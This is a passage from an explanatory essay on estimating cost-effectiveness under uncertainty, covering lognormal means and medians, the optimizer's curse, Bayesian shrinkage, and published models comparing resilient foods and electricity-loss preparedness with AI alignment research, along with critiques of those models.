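For the alignment chain, the median is 0.3 points per million dollars but the mean is 2.4, about eight times as high. The highest 5% of draws contribute nearly two thirds of the mean. Estimating the mean precisely also takes many draws. The standard error would be about 25% of the mean with 1,000 simple random draws, and is about 4% with 32,000.

An analyst can therefore raise an option's expected value by becoming less sure about it, without any new evidence that it works. Suppose the analyst decides that 0.1% to 10% was too confident a range for the effect of doubling the work, and widens it to 0.032% to 32%. The median is still 1%, but the mean rises from 2.7% to 9%, so the expected value of alignment research rises 3.4-fold.

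This may be the right conclusion if very large effects really are more likely than the analyst first thought. But an analyst who was confident about the mean and unsure only about the spread would have to lower the median to about 0.3% to keep the mean at 2.7% with a thousandfold range. The 5th and 95th percentiles of a lognormal determine its median, so an analyst who widens both ends by the same factor keeps the median the same and raises the mean, perhaps without intending to.

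Averages of ratios can mislead in a similar way. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading*, describes a hypothetical intervention that costs $10,000 and is equally likely to save 1, 100 or 199 lives. It saves 100 lives on average, so a funder who pays for many such interventions spends about $100 per life. Averaging the cost per life over the three outcomes instead gives about $3,400, almost entirely because of the outcome in which the intervention saves only one life.

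Averaging the effect per dollar avoids that problem, but it overstates the value of a whole project whose cost is uncertain. Denkenberger and colleagues use a 90% range of $26 million to $190 million for the cost of a food program. If that cost is lognormal and independent of the benefit, the average effect per dollar is 44% higher than the average effect divided by the average cost.

### Three ways to compare two options

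Once a model has produced a distribution for each option, a funder can compare their medians, compare their means, or ask how often one beats the other. For independent lognormal options A and B with medians *m*, the formulas are

- ratio of means = (*m*(A)/*m*(B)) × exp((σ²(A) − σ²(B))/2)
- probability that A beats B = Φ(ln(*m*(A)/*m*(B)) / √(σ²(A) + σ²(B)))

where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve is below *x*. The option with the higher median always wins more than half the draws, however wide the distributions are. But widening the other option's distribution can make that option's mean as high as one likes.

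Suppose the foundation's models gave the food proposal a median of 30 points per million dollars, with a 90% range of 10 to 90, and the alignment proposal a median of 10 points, with a 90% range of 0.35 to 280. The food proposal has three times the median and scores higher in 70% of the draws. But the alignment proposal has a mean of 79 points, compared with 37 for the food proposal, so a funder who ranks by expected value would choose the alignment proposal.

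The two versions of the published comparison show the same conflict between mean and probability on a smaller scale. Denkenberger and colleagues report that the average dollar spent on a full food program has 20 times the mean cost-effectiveness of alignment research in the survey-based version, and 10 times in the version with Sandberg's figures. Yet the probability that food is better is lower in the survey-based version, at 92% compared with 97%. The survey-based distribution for food is far wider, with a thousandfold range rather than a thirtyfold one. The extra width raises its mean but also produces more draws in which alignment research is more cost-effective.

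Denkenberger and colleagues consider the probabilities more robust than the ratio of means, which is very sensitive to the variance. A rough check supports this. Lognormal distributions fitted to the survey-based version's published 90% ranges give a 96% probability that food is better, close to the reported 92%, but a ratio of means of about 215, compared with the reported 20. The means depend heavily on the top 5% of draws, and the ranges show where those draws begin but not how far they extend.

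The probability that food is better, however, gives the same weight to a draw in which food is slightly better as to one in which it is a thousand times better. A funder who wants to do the most good on average needs the means, even though they are less reliable.

### The optimizer's curse when errors multiply

In the charity simulations, an error added lives to an estimate or subtracted them. In a model that multiplies its inputs, an error is more naturally treated as a factor by which the estimate is too high or too low. Here, an error of one order of magnitude means that the base-10 logarithm of this factor has a standard deviation of one, so about two thirds of estimates fall within a factor of ten of the true value.

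For 10 and 100 equally good options, the expected disappointment was 1.54 and 2.51 standard deviations of the error. When errors are multiplicative, these figures become exponents. If the errors for ten equally good options have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the winner's value is typically overstated by a factor of 10^1.54, or about 35. With a hundred options and a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, the factor is 10^(2 × 2.51), or about 100,000.

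| Typical error | 2 options | 10 options | 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half an order of magnitude | 1.9 | 6 | 18 |
| One order of magnitude | 3.7 | 35 | 320 |
| Two orders of magnitude | 13 | 1,200 | 100,000 |

These overstatement factors are calculated for independent errors and equally good options. With ten options and errors of one order of magnitude, the 90% range is about 4-fold to 370-fold. Real differences between the options reduce the overstatement: if the true values also vary by one order of magnitude, the typical factor falls from 35 to 12.

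The table assumes that an estimate is as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low by the same factor. Such estimates are biased upward in Smith and Winkler's sense, because a tenfold overestimate of an option worth 10 points adds 90 points, while a tenfold underestimate subtracts only 9. With errors of one order of magnitude, a single estimate averages 14 times the true value, even before any selection. Dividing every estimate by 14 would make each one right on average, but the highest of ten would still average between seven and eight times its true value. In the median case, it would be only about twice its true value.

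The alignment chain's 800-fold range describes beliefs rather than measured errors, but an error that wide would be about 0.9 orders of magnitude on this table's scale.

### Correlations, limits and all-or-nothing inputs

The addition rule requires independent inputs. If the multiplied inputs tend to be high or low together, high values offset low ones less often and the product spreads further. Six independent tenfold factors give a 280-fold range, but a correlation of 0.2 between the logarithms of each pair widens it to 2,900-fold, and a correlation of 0.5 widens it to 38,000-fold. A perfect correlation gives the full millionfold range.

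Some inputs to the alignment chain are probably correlated. People who think the total existential risk is high often think so because of AI, so they would also give AI a larger share of it. A correlation of 0.5 between total risk and AI's share would widen the 800-fold range to nearly 1,300-fold and raise the mean by a third. A high risk might also attract more researchers, which would narrow the range because the model divides by the number of researchers. A correlation of 0.5 between total risk and community size, with no other correlations, would reduce the range to about 480-fold.

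Ignoring correlation between steps can also distort a single estimate. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver had assumed a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. According to titotal, his most likely mistake was ignoring the correlation between stages, because a candidate who survives the early ones is probably stronger than he first seemed. If the chance had been 50% at the first stage but 80% at each later one, the product would have been 16%.

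Lognormal distributions also have no upper limit, so they can produce impossible probabilities above 100%. This hardly matters for a range of 0.1% to 10%. With the stretched range of 0.032% to 32%, however, only 1.4% of draws exceed 100%, but they account for 46% of the mean. Replacing those draws with 100% lowers the mean from 9% to about 6%, so widening the range raises the expected value of alignment research 2.4-fold instead of 3.4-fold.

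The approximation can also err in the other direction. Survey answers on the long-term damage from a nuclear war averaged 42%, but a lognormal with the same 90% range has a mean of only 24%, and about 4% of its draws are impossible losses of more than 100%. Denkenberger and colleagues avoided these problems by sampling the survey answers directly. For the inputs on existential risk, they used beta distributions, which stay between 0 and 100%.

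The model uses an ordinary bell curve for the size of the research community, which has the opposite problem. With a 90% range of 90 to 1,000, the curve gives about a 2% chance of a negative number of researchers. The model divides by this number, so draws just above zero would make each researcher look enormously effective unless the program excluded those draws.

The rule fails for inputs that are nearly all-or-nothing. Suppose we replace the lognormal for the effect of doubling the work with a 10% chance that doubling it averts 27% of bad outcomes and a 90% chance that doubling it averts none, because the problem turns out to be either easy enough to solve without the extra work or too hard to solve even with it. The mean is still 2.7%, but the median is zero. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so this input has no log variance to add. Alignment research would then have the same expected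 value as before, but it could win at most 10% of the draws against a food program that always does some good.

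## The case for ranking by expected value, and the published comparisons

A funder who ranks by expected value would rate that all-or-nothing alignment program equal to one with the same mean and a guaranteed effect. There is a good reason to do this when the benefit is a lower risk of extinction, though it may look reckless. Suppose one grant is certain to cut the risk by 50 in a million, while another has even odds of cutting it by 100 in a million or not at all. Either grant has a 50-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction, so choosing the first for its reliability would not reduce the overall risk any further.

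The same reasoning applies when the means differ. In the earlier example, a funder who chose food because it ranked first in 70% of the draws would give up an average of 42 points per million dollars, if the models were right.

### Why use the estimates at all

The foundation has to decide what to do with its $10 million, even if it decides to keep the money. If it ignores the models because they are uncertain, it still needs some view of how much good each proposal would do, and an unstated view can be just as wrong. Denkenberger and colleagues argue that setting priorities by their effects on the far future requires accepting large uncertainty. They add that people judging without a model tend to neglect distant benefits and differences of scale, such as that between a 1% risk and a 0.1% risk, while a model accounts for both automatically.

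An explicit model also shows where people disagree. The survey's mean estimate of the lasting damage from a nuclear war was six times Sandberg's, which makes preparing for one six times as valuable if the other inputs stay the same. Someone who believes a war would destroy 20% of humanity's potential can enter that figure and get a new result, which they couldn't do with a program officer's hunch.

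The estimates can also rank the options correctly if they are all too high by the same factor. But this argument is weak for the choice between food and alignment research. Denkenberger and colleagues based one submodel on dollars spent and adapted the other from work that counts researchers, and they acknowledge that biases in such different structures can't be expected to cancel.

The most important argument is that good inputs already contain the analyst's priors. The food model's nuclear war input is an example. An earlier analysis of false alarms gave a 90% range of 0.02% to 7% a year for an inadvertent war between the United States and Russia. Denkenberger and colleagues represented this with a beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α + β). Each year without a war adds one to β. The 47 quiet years since 1975 therefore changed the mean as follows:

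- before: 0.61 / (0.61 + 30.19) = 2.0%
- after: 0.61 / (0.61 + 77.19) = 0.8%

If every input received this treatment, and the analyst combined them correctly, the optimizer's curse would disappear. Let *m* be an option's expected value given all the evidence, including what the analyst already knew. By definition, the true value minus *m* averages zero for every option, whatever the evidence is. The evidence also determines which option has the highest *m*, so the average is zero for the winner too. A funder with such estimates should choose the option with the highest *m*, and any further discount would be a mistake.

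The proof requires the analyst's beliefs to be reasonable for the result as a whole. For nuclear war, the first estimate could be corrected with at least 47 years of observations, but no such record exists for the share of AI catastrophes that more research would avert.

### The 2022 food model

The main published application of this approach to resilience and alignment is the February 2022 food paper by Denkenberger and colleagues. It predates ChatGPT and gives GPT-3 as its example of recent progress, so its figures for AI are out of date.

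The food submodel covers nuclear wars whose smoke causes a nuclear winter, and shocks that cut world food production by about 10%, such as a volcanic eruption, a crop disease or a regional nuclear war. The model doesn't include any benefit from hardening society against a hostile AI, so a funder can't use its results to decide whether to pay for cyberdefense or pandemic defenses as protection against misused or misaligned AI.

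The two versions differ only on the food side. For the survey-based version, ALLFED wrote to 32 researchers on global catastrophic risk, and eight replied. Of the eight, four had ties to ALLFED and two were authors of the paper. The survey asked how much each catastrophe would reduce humanity's potential and how much spending about $100 million on preparation would reduce that loss. The remaining inputs came from earlier publications and from Denkenberger. In the expert version, Sandberg alone supplied the inputs.

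The mean inputs show how the model works and where the versions disagree:

| Mean input | Survey-based version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a full-scale nuclear war per year | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Chance of a 10% food shortfall per year | 3% | 0.9% |
| Years for which the preparation stays useful | 20 | 75 |
| Potential lost after a nuclear war | 42% | 7% |
| Potential lost after a 10% shortfall | 13% | 0.03% |
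| Share of the war loss that preparation averts | 30% | 20% |
| Share of the shortfall loss that preparation averts | 30% | 30% |
| Cost of the program | $80 million | $40 million |

The chances of war are lower than 0.8% because the model continues the updating into future years, assuming that they stay peaceful.

As a rough calculation, multiplying the survey-based means gives about 190 points per million dollars from nuclear war and 290 from the smaller shortfalls. Sandberg's means give about 130 points from nuclear war and only 1.5 from the shortfalls. The totals differ less than fourfold, but more than half of the survey-based total depends on the estimate that a 10% shortfall would destroy 13% of humanity's long-term potential. Sandberg's estimate of that loss is over 400 times lower.

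The rough calculation leaves out a small deduction for *moral hazard*, the risk that a backup food plan would make governments less careful about nuclear weapons. Denkenberger and colleagues estimated this deduction from Cold War history. Research on nuclear winter raised the expected death toll of a nuclear war about tenfold, and arsenals then shrank by about 20%, which might have reduced the damage from a war by 10%. They inferred that moral hazard would reduce a food program's benefit by about 1%. The survey-based version uses a mean of 4% to allow for error, and Sandberg's uses 0.4%.

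The survey-based version counts only an inadvertent war between the United States and Russia, which works against resilient foods because it omits deliberate attacks and any war involving China. But the survey itself probably favors resilient foods. Denkenberger and colleagues warn that ALLFED members may overestimate both the damage and the benefit of preparing, and that the questions assumed a war would do lasting harm and that preparation would reduce that harm. The program picks one of the eight survey answers at random in each draw, so a single person's extreme answer appears in about one draw in eight.

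### Results at three levels of spending

For the average dollar of a full food program, the survey-based version gives a 90% range of 2 to 2,000 points per million dollars, and Sandberg's gives 30 to 800. Both versions give a range of 0.02 to 10 points for alignment research.

The comparison also depends on how much money each field already has. The model assumes that benefits grow with the logarithm of total spending, which makes the value of the next dollar proportional to one divided by the amount spent so far. Less than $1 million had gone directly into resilient foods. If the total rises from $1 million to $100 million, the first new dollar is worth about 21 times the average dollar, and the last one about a fifth of the average. The alignment figures, by contrast, are for a dollar added after an expected $3 billion. Denkenberger and colleagues report the following results:

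| Dollar spent on resilient foods | Ratio of means, survey-based | Probability that food is better, survey-based | Ratio of means, Sandberg | Probability that food is better, Sandberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next dollar in 2022 | 400 | 98% | 100 | 99% |
| Average dollar of the program | 20 | 92% | 10 | 97% |
| Last dollar of the program | 6 | 84% | 4 | 93% |

These probabilities are from the published version. A preprint with an older abstract gives slightly higher ones. According to the paper's text, the next dollar was worth 5 times the average in the survey-based version and 3 times in Sandberg's, but the ratios in the table imply 20 and 10, which agree with the logarithmic assumption.

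The 98% and 99% figures therefore come from comparing the first substantial funding for an almost unfunded field with additional funding for a much larger one. They support a first grant for resilient foods but are weaker evidence for funding the whole program. Denkenberger and colleagues suggest that some of the first money could pay for research into whether more is justified.

They trust the probabilities more than the ratios, which depend more on the width of the distributions. In an illustrative calculation with lognormal distributions, making the survey-based range for food ten times wider around the same median multiplies food's mean by about 5.6 but lowers the probability that food is better only from 96% to 93%.

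A funder who accepts the case for expected value still needs the ratio, which the headline confidence of 84% to 99% does not provide.

### How many inputs had to change

Denkenberger and colleagues tested how easily their conclusion could be reversed. They set food inputs, one after another, to the pessimistic ends of their 90% ranges until alignment research had the higher mean. They compared alignment research with the next dollar spent on food, the case most favorable to food.

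The survey-based version needed three changes: a very low chance of nuclear war, almost no lasting harm from a 10% shortfall, and preparation that averts only 3% of the war loss. The ratio then fell from 400 to 0.22. Sandberg's version needed five changes, because its ranges are narrower and each change makes less difference. Its ratio fell from 100 to 0.44.

Such a test can make a result look more secure than it is. If the three inputs are independent, all of them will be at or beyond their pessimistic ends only once in 8,000 draws. Yet the same model gives alignment research a 2% chance of beating the next dollar for food, which is 160 times as likely. The chance is higher because many milder combinations can also reverse the result, including some with favorable draws on the alignment side. The test covered only the ratio of means and varied only the food inputs. Denkenberger and colleagues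 expected that fewer changes would bring the probabilities below 50%.

### Preparing for a loss of electricity

The same four researchers published a companion paper in 2021, *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*. It examines solar storms, pandemics and other threats that could stop industry in one region or worldwide. The preparedness program it evaluates would cost about $30 million. Of that, about $5 million would buy a backup radio network with 10 two-way stations and 4,000 receivers, enough to put 80% of the world's population within about 40 kilometers of a receiver. The rest would pay for response plans and tested instructions on producing food and clean water without industry.

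The paper mentions that people might deliberately shut down the world's electricity to stop a rogue AI, but the model has no separate input for this. It uses a slightly modified alignment submodel, with a 90% range of 0.008 to 5 points per million dollars.

One version relies partly on a poll of the audience at a 2018 conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Sandberg supplied the other version. The two versions differ mainly on whether the program would work after a global loss of industry. The poll implied that it would avert 40% of the long-term loss, while Sandberg's mean estimate was 3%.

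| Dollar spent on preparation | Ratio of means, poll-based | Probability that preparation is better, poll-based | Ratio of means, Sandberg | Probability that preparation is better, Sandberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next dollar in 2021 | 5,000 | over 99% | 20 | 99% |
| Average dollar of the program | 100 | 95% | 0.2 | 76% |
| Last dollar of the program | 20 | 88% | 0.05 | 50% |

The choice of measure matters in Sandberg's version. For the average dollar, preparation is more likely to be better, but alignment research has a mean five times as high. For the last dollar, the two are equally likely to be better, but alignment research has a mean 20 times as high. According to the paper, Sandberg's distribution for preparation is much narrower than the one for alignment research, which gets its high mean from a small chance of a very large effect.

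In the reversal test for the next dollar, the poll-based version needed seven pessimistic inputs and Sandberg's needed four.

### A tenfold gap in the reported ratios

The published ranges and the published ratios of means don't fit together. For the survey-based food model, the midpoints of the ranges, taken on a logarithmic scale, imply that the median for food is 140 times the median for alignment research. The food distribution is also the wider of the two, which should make the ratio of means even higher, yet the reported ratio is 20. The table extends the earlier lognormal check to all four versions, using the published 90% ranges for the average dollar:

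| Version | Ratio of means implied by the ranges | Ratio reported | Probability implied by the ranges | Probability reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, survey-based | 215 | 20 | 96% | 92% |
| Food, Sandberg | 96 | 10 | 99.7% | 97% |
| Electricity, poll-based | 1,000 | 100 | 94% | 95% |
| Electricity, Sandberg | 1.6 | 0.2 | 74% | 76% |

The probabilities agree to within about four percentage points, but every reported ratio is 8 to 11 times lower than the ranges imply. Rounding in the published percentiles could explain only a factor of about two. The fitted shape doesn't explain the gap either, at least for food. Multiplying the mean inputs gives about 480 points per million dollars for the survey-based version, 130 for Sandberg's and a little under 2 for alignment research, so the ratios to alignment research are roughly 270 and 75.

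The gap is about the same size in all four versions, so its most likely source is the part they share, the alignment submodel. To produce the reported food ratios, alignment research would need a mean of 25 to 30 points, well above the 95th percentile of its range. A few draws in which the number of researchers is close to zero could raise the mean this far while barely changing the percentiles or the probabilities. The published figures don't show whether this happened.

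If it did, the reported ratios understate the case for resilience within the models. Sandberg's electricity version would then favor preparation by expected value as well as by probability, though only slightly.

### The Unjournal evaluations

*The Unjournal*, a project that commissions public evaluations of research, chose the food paper as its first subject. The three evaluators gave it overall ratings of 40, 80 and 65 out of 100.

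The lowest rating came from a cost-effectiveness analyst, Bates (2023), in *Evaluation 1 of "Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes"*. Bates considered the topic important but thought it would be "premature to reallocate funding" from AI risk to food because of this paper alone. Bates objected that a mediocre food program can look excellent beside a poor alignment program, and that the paper never compares either with doing nothing. Bates also suggested that companies might develop resilient foods anyway if the foods would be profitable in a crisis, in which case a donor's money would achieve less. Denkenberger and colleagues had argued that neither companies nor disaster agencies were focusing on global catastrophes.

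Bates also found the cost implausible. The model assumes that roughly $86 million of research and planning would avert a large part of the harm from a nuclear war. For that to happen, food producers and distribution networks would have to survive and switch to the new methods when war came. If the full program cost ten times as much for the same benefit, the reported ratio for the average dollar would fall from 20 to 2 in the survey-based version and from 10 to 1 in Sandberg's.

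A related criticism was that if $86 million buys an all-or-nothing invention, the first million may achieve nothing, and the very high ratios for the next dollar would have no basis. This objection is serious for pilot plants, but less so for cheap early steps such as telling governments which foods they could produce.

Bates pointed out that the pessimistic ends used in the reversal test were only as reliable as the authors' own ranges. The survey's 5th percentile, for example, is the lowest of eight answers. The criticism is fair, but a single input would have to be extremely wrong to reverse the result for the next dollar. In the survey-based version, preparation would have to stay useful for less than three weeks instead of 20 years.

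Bates also warned that the probability of being better can favor poor but uncertain options, and proposed a ranking statistic called SUCRA instead. The warning applies when there are several options, because a poor option with a very wide range can then be the most likely to come first. With only two options, SUCRA equals the probability that Denkenberger and colleagues reported.

Hanea (2023), a specialist in expert judgment, gave the highest rating in *Evaluation 2 of "Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes"*. Hanea found the paper clear but noted that nobody had tested how a different model structure would change the results, and questioned whether nuclear and AI risks were independent. Janzwood (2023), a political scientist, disclosed a friendship with Sandberg and did not rate the methods in *Evaluation 3 of "Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient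 foods for global catastrophes"*. Janzwood worried that policymakers would mistake a figure like 84% for the outcome of repeated trials, and suggested also describing the confidence in words.

Denkenberger, Sandberg and two colleagues wrote in *Authors' response to Unjournal evaluations of "Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods"* (2023) that they had compared resilient foods with AGI safety to show the merit of resilient foods, not to move money away from AGI safety. They said Sandberg had not seen the survey-based inputs before choosing his own. They agreed that nuclear and AI risks interact in many ways, for instance if AI systems become part of nuclear command, but considered these interactions too complex to model in the same paper.

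Denkenberger and colleagues also made a comparison without using their alignment submodel. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, had estimated the effect of its last dollar at 0.05 basis points of existential risk per billion dollars, or 0.005 points per million. The reply gives the median for the food program as 500 basis points per billion, or 50 points per million, 10,000 times as high. This answers part of Bates's objection, since it compares food with what a large funder could otherwise buy. But the food figure still depends on the same eight survey responses and the same cost.

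They conceded that their cost estimate was "likely low" and said they had since raised it, but gave no new figure. A later review, *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (2025), still lists economic analyses and trials of rapid deployment as future research.

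## The case for pulling estimates toward a prior

None of the published models compares its final result with what similar grants usually achieve. Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse adds that comparison. The funder combines each estimate with a prior to get an updated belief, called a *posterior*, and ranks the options by their posterior means.

### The shrinkage formula

Suppose the prior is a bell curve with mean *m* and standard deviation τ, and estimates scatter around the true value μ in a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Bayes' rule multiplies the two curves, so the posterior probability of each possible μ is proportional to

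exp(−(μ − *m*)²/2τ²) × exp(−(V − μ)²/2σ²)

The product is another bell curve. Its peak is at the value of μ for which (μ − *m*)/τ² equals (V − μ)/σ², and solving for μ gives

posterior mean = *m* + B(V − *m*), where B = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

The shrinkage factor B is the share of the estimate's distance from the prior mean that the funder keeps. The posterior variance is Bσ².

The philosopher Toby Ord gave a familiar example in a comment on a GiveWell post. Someone who scores 150 on an IQ test should expect a lower score on a second test, because the population averages 100 and some of the first score was probably luck. If true scores have a standard deviation of 15 and test errors have a standard deviation of 5, B is 225/250, or 0.9, and the best forecast is 145.

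Choosing the option with the highest posterior mean removes the expected disappointment if the prior and the assumed size of the errors are correct and the options are independent. Each posterior mean is then the option's expected value given all the evidence, which is right on average even for the chosen option, as the earlier proof showed.

The corrected estimates are biased in Smith and Winkler's sense. If B is 0.8 and the prior mean is zero, the corrected estimates for a charity that truly saves 200 lives will average 160. But a funder knows only the estimate, and among charities with the same estimate, the corrected figure equals the average number of lives they truly save.

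In titotal's simulation, true effects averaged zero and had a spread of 100 lives. The errors in the estimates had a spread of 50 lives for grounded charities and 200 for speculative ones. B, the fraction by which each estimate is multiplied, is therefore 100²/(100² + 50²), or 0.8, for grounded charities and 100²/(100² + 200²), or 0.2, for speculative ones. An estimate of 250 lives becomes 200 for a grounded charity and 50 for a speculative one, so a speculative charity needs an estimate four times as high to rank equally.

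When titotal reran the simulation with 30 grounded charities and these corrections, the winner's estimate was as likely to be too low as too high. When the ranking included both grounded and speculative charities, a grounded one came first about 90% of the time. The corrected estimates identified the better of the top grounded charity and the top speculative one in about 75% of runs, compared with about 30% without the corrections. Following the corrected ranking also saved the most lives, though a simple calculation puts the average at about 157 per million dollars, only slightly more than the 155 from ignoring the speculative charities.

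### When the order changes

Shrinkage can't reorder options that share a prior and have equally noisy estimates, but unequal noise can change the order. When two options share a prior mean and both estimates are above it, the option with the lower estimate moves ahead if

B(lower) / B(higher) > (V(higher) − *m*) / (V(lower) − *m*)

If the foundation's prior is a bell curve with a mean and standard deviation of 20 points, alignment's estimate of 60 is 40 points above the mean and food's estimate of 40 is 20 points above it. Food therefore moves ahead if its shrinkage factor is more than twice alignment's. With an error of 10 points for food and 40 for alignment, the factors are 0.8 and 0.2, which gives posterior means of 36 for food and 28 for alignment.

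Shrinkage can also favor the option with the noisier estimate, because a low estimate from an unreliable method is weak evidence that the option is poor. If the estimates had been 10 for food and 5 for alignment, both below the prior mean, the corrected estimates would be 12 for food and 17 for alignment.

Different priors can change the ranking of interventions even when their estimates are equally noisy. A funder with good reason to expect more from alignment grants in general would shrink the estimates for those grants toward a higher value. The shrinkage factor B depends only on the ratio of the noise in the estimates (σ) to the spread of true values (τ), so a field whose true values vary more can have noisier estimates without needing more shrinkage.

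On review sites, averages based on fewer reviews are noisier. BeerAdvocate calculates a beer's score as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66. For a beer with *v* real reviews, this is the shrinkage formula with B = *v*/(*v* + 10). Three reviews averaging 5 stars give a score of 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 give 4.70. The choice of ten is a judgment, and the site's rankings changed dramatically when it chose a smaller number.

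### Estimates that may be wrong by a factor

For estimates that span orders of magnitude, the same derivation applies to the logarithms. Let *m* now be the prior median, and let τ and σ be the standard deviations of the natural logarithms of the true values and of the errors. Then

- posterior median = *m* × (V/*m*)^B
- posterior mean = posterior median × exp(Bσ²/2)

The second line contains the posterior variance because a lognormal distribution's mean is higher than its median. The table applies both formulas to the alignment proposal's estimate of 60 points, using the foundation's original prior, which has a median of 20 points and a 90% range of 5 to 80.

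| Nine in ten estimates are within a factor of | B | Posterior median | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 48 | 52 |
| 6 | 0.37 | 30 | 38 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 25 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 21 | 29 |

As the noise grows without limit, B approaches zero, Bσ² approaches τ², and the posterior mean approaches the prior mean of 28.5 points. A worthless estimate therefore leaves the funder's belief unchanged. An analyst who sets a speculative proposal's value to zero because the estimate is unreliable has adjusted too far, unless the prior mean was also zero.

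The variance term can change which intervention ranks first. Suppose food estimates are usually within a factor of 2 and alignment estimates within a factor of 16. Food's estimate of 40 then gives a posterior mean of 37 points, ahead of alignment's 33. Alignment would need an estimate of about 110 to rank above food by posterior mean, but about 320 to do so by posterior median.

Like the earlier table of overstatement factors, these formulas assume that an estimate is as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low by the same factor. Such errors average to a factor above one, a point that Guy Srinivasan, another commenter on the GiveWell post, raised. If an analyst has already scaled the estimates down to allow for this, they need a smaller correction.

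### Karnofsky's argument against literal estimates

In the 2011 GiveWell post *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)*, co-founder Holden Karnofsky criticizes donors who multiply rough guesses together and treat the product as the expected value of a donation. He argues that the product needs a Bayesian adjustment, that people can rarely make this adjustment well with an explicit formula, and that the discounts they apply instead are usually much too small.

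One argument Karnofsky criticized came from Will Crouch of Giving What We Can, an organization that encourages effective donations. Crouch considered a charity that treated children for parasitic worms at an estimated cost of $3.40 per year of healthy life. Even if the 26% of its budget that went to advocacy and other work achieved nothing, the cost would rise only to $4.60, so Crouch thought donors could recommend the charity without investigating that work. Karnofsky objected that this kind of adjustment does not depend on how noisy the $3.40 estimate is.

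Karnofsky also thought that taking estimates literally leads to absurd choices. Someone who did so would let a child drown rather than ruin a $1,000 suit, on a wild guess that $1,000 for medical research saves two lives. Donors would have little reason to pay for skeptical investigation of their favorite cause, and charities could attract money by publishing impressive estimates and concealing their results.

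Karnofsky based his formal argument on the normal model, which Dario Amodei had worked out for GiveWell. But Karnofsky trusted the intuitions more than the model, and didn't think GiveWell could write down a suitable prior for charities. Nobody knows whether the prior for a deworming program should be based on other deworming programs, all health charities or all charitable spending. Karnofsky believed that experience gives people a better prior than any they could justify in writing, and he preferred to state an intuition openly and let others challenge it.

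The model still supports several of Karnofsky's rules of thumb, such as trusting a conclusion more when unrelated lines of analysis support it. If a single estimate has B = 0.2, the average of four independent estimates of the same quality has B = 0.5, and the average of sixteen has B = 0.8. But if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, B can't rise above one third no matter how many estimates the funder collects. Karnofsky also rejected the idea that someone with a weak prior can take rough estimates literally, because even a very wide prior matters when the estimate is noisier than the prior is wide.

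Ord agreed that estimates should be adjusted but replied that the post had conflated two issues. He argued that donors should still maximize expected value, and that the mistake was calculating it from raw figures. Amodei answered that the practical problem is fundamental, because expected value is often too hard to calculate well explicitly, and rougher concepts can lead to better decisions. Another commenter, Jonah S., objected that the value of charities may differ by many orders of magnitude, and that unquantified intuition often misses such differences. This is a serious problem for Karnofsky's approach when choosing between food and alignment research, where intuition has to replace both the prior and the calculation.

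### When the error grows with the claim

One of Karnofsky's results concerns *Pascal's mugging*, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens enormous harm if refused. However unlikely the threat is, the stranger can name a harm large enough that paying seems to have the higher expected value.

In Karnofsky's version, the prior for the value of an action has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Someone claims a value of X, on a basis so weak that the error also has a standard deviation of X. Then B = 1/(1 + X²), and

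posterior mean = X/(1 + X²)

The adjusted value is highest when X is 1. Above 1, a bigger claim is worth less, because B falls faster than the claim rises. The formula makes a claim of one million worth one millionth, whereas the seemingly cautious assumption of a 99.99% chance that the claim is baseless still leaves it worth 100.

The posterior mean falls only if the error grows quickly with the size of the claim. If the error stayed at 1, the funder would halve every claim. If it grew with the square root of the claim, the posterior mean would level off at 1.

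The result also depends on the thin tails of the normal distribution, which make very large true values practically impossible. Ord replied that neither a normal nor a lognormal prior is right for Pascal's mugging. The fall disappears if the prior's tails are heavy enough, as a calculation with the *Cauchy distribution* shows. This distribution looks like a normal distribution in the middle, but its tails are so heavy that it has no defined mean.

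| Size of the claim and of its error | Posterior mean, bell-curve prior | Posterior mean, Cauchy prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.95 |

With the Cauchy prior, the posterior mean never falls, but it levels off just above 0.95, so the mugger gains almost nothing by exaggerating. With heavier tails, the posterior mean would grow without limit as the claims got larger, and with slightly lighter ones it would still fall, only more slowly. Karnofsky answered that most of the post's argument doesn't depend on the exact shape of the prior.

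In the lognormal model used for the foundation, too, the posterior always rises with the estimate, even though an error of a factor of 16 grows in proportion to the claim. With B = 0.2, an estimate must rise 32-fold to double the posterior mean. A funder using that model should heavily discount an enormous estimate for alignment research, but has no reason to prefer a smaller estimate of the same quality.

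### How GiveWell discounts its estimates

GiveWell's best-known discount is for deworming. A trial in Kenya found that people who had received treatment as children earned and consumed about 11% more as adults. GiveWell multiplies this effect by 0.13, because no other study has replicated it and because it seems too large given the trial's modest effects on schooling and other intermediate outcomes.

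Cohen explains the factor of 0.13 in *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay*. GiveWell's prior, based on the ways that deworming could plausibly affect income, was an effect of about 1%. The trial raised this to about 1.4%, which is 13% of the measured effect. The shrinkage factor B is only about 0.04, because the best guess moved 0.4 percentage points from the prior toward an estimate almost 10 points away. In the normal model, a single update this small would imply that the trial's error was nearly five times as large as the spread of plausible effects. GiveWell's actual method is less formal and combines several judgments.

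The difference matters when the measured effect changes. Cohen also treated the trial's three follow-up surveys as separate estimates, to allow for the possibility that the benefits fade:

| Years after treatment | Measured effect | Factor applied | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10 | 23% | 0.07 | 1.6% |
| About 15 | 19% | 0.08 | 1.5% |
| About 20 | 7% | 0.19 | 1.3% |

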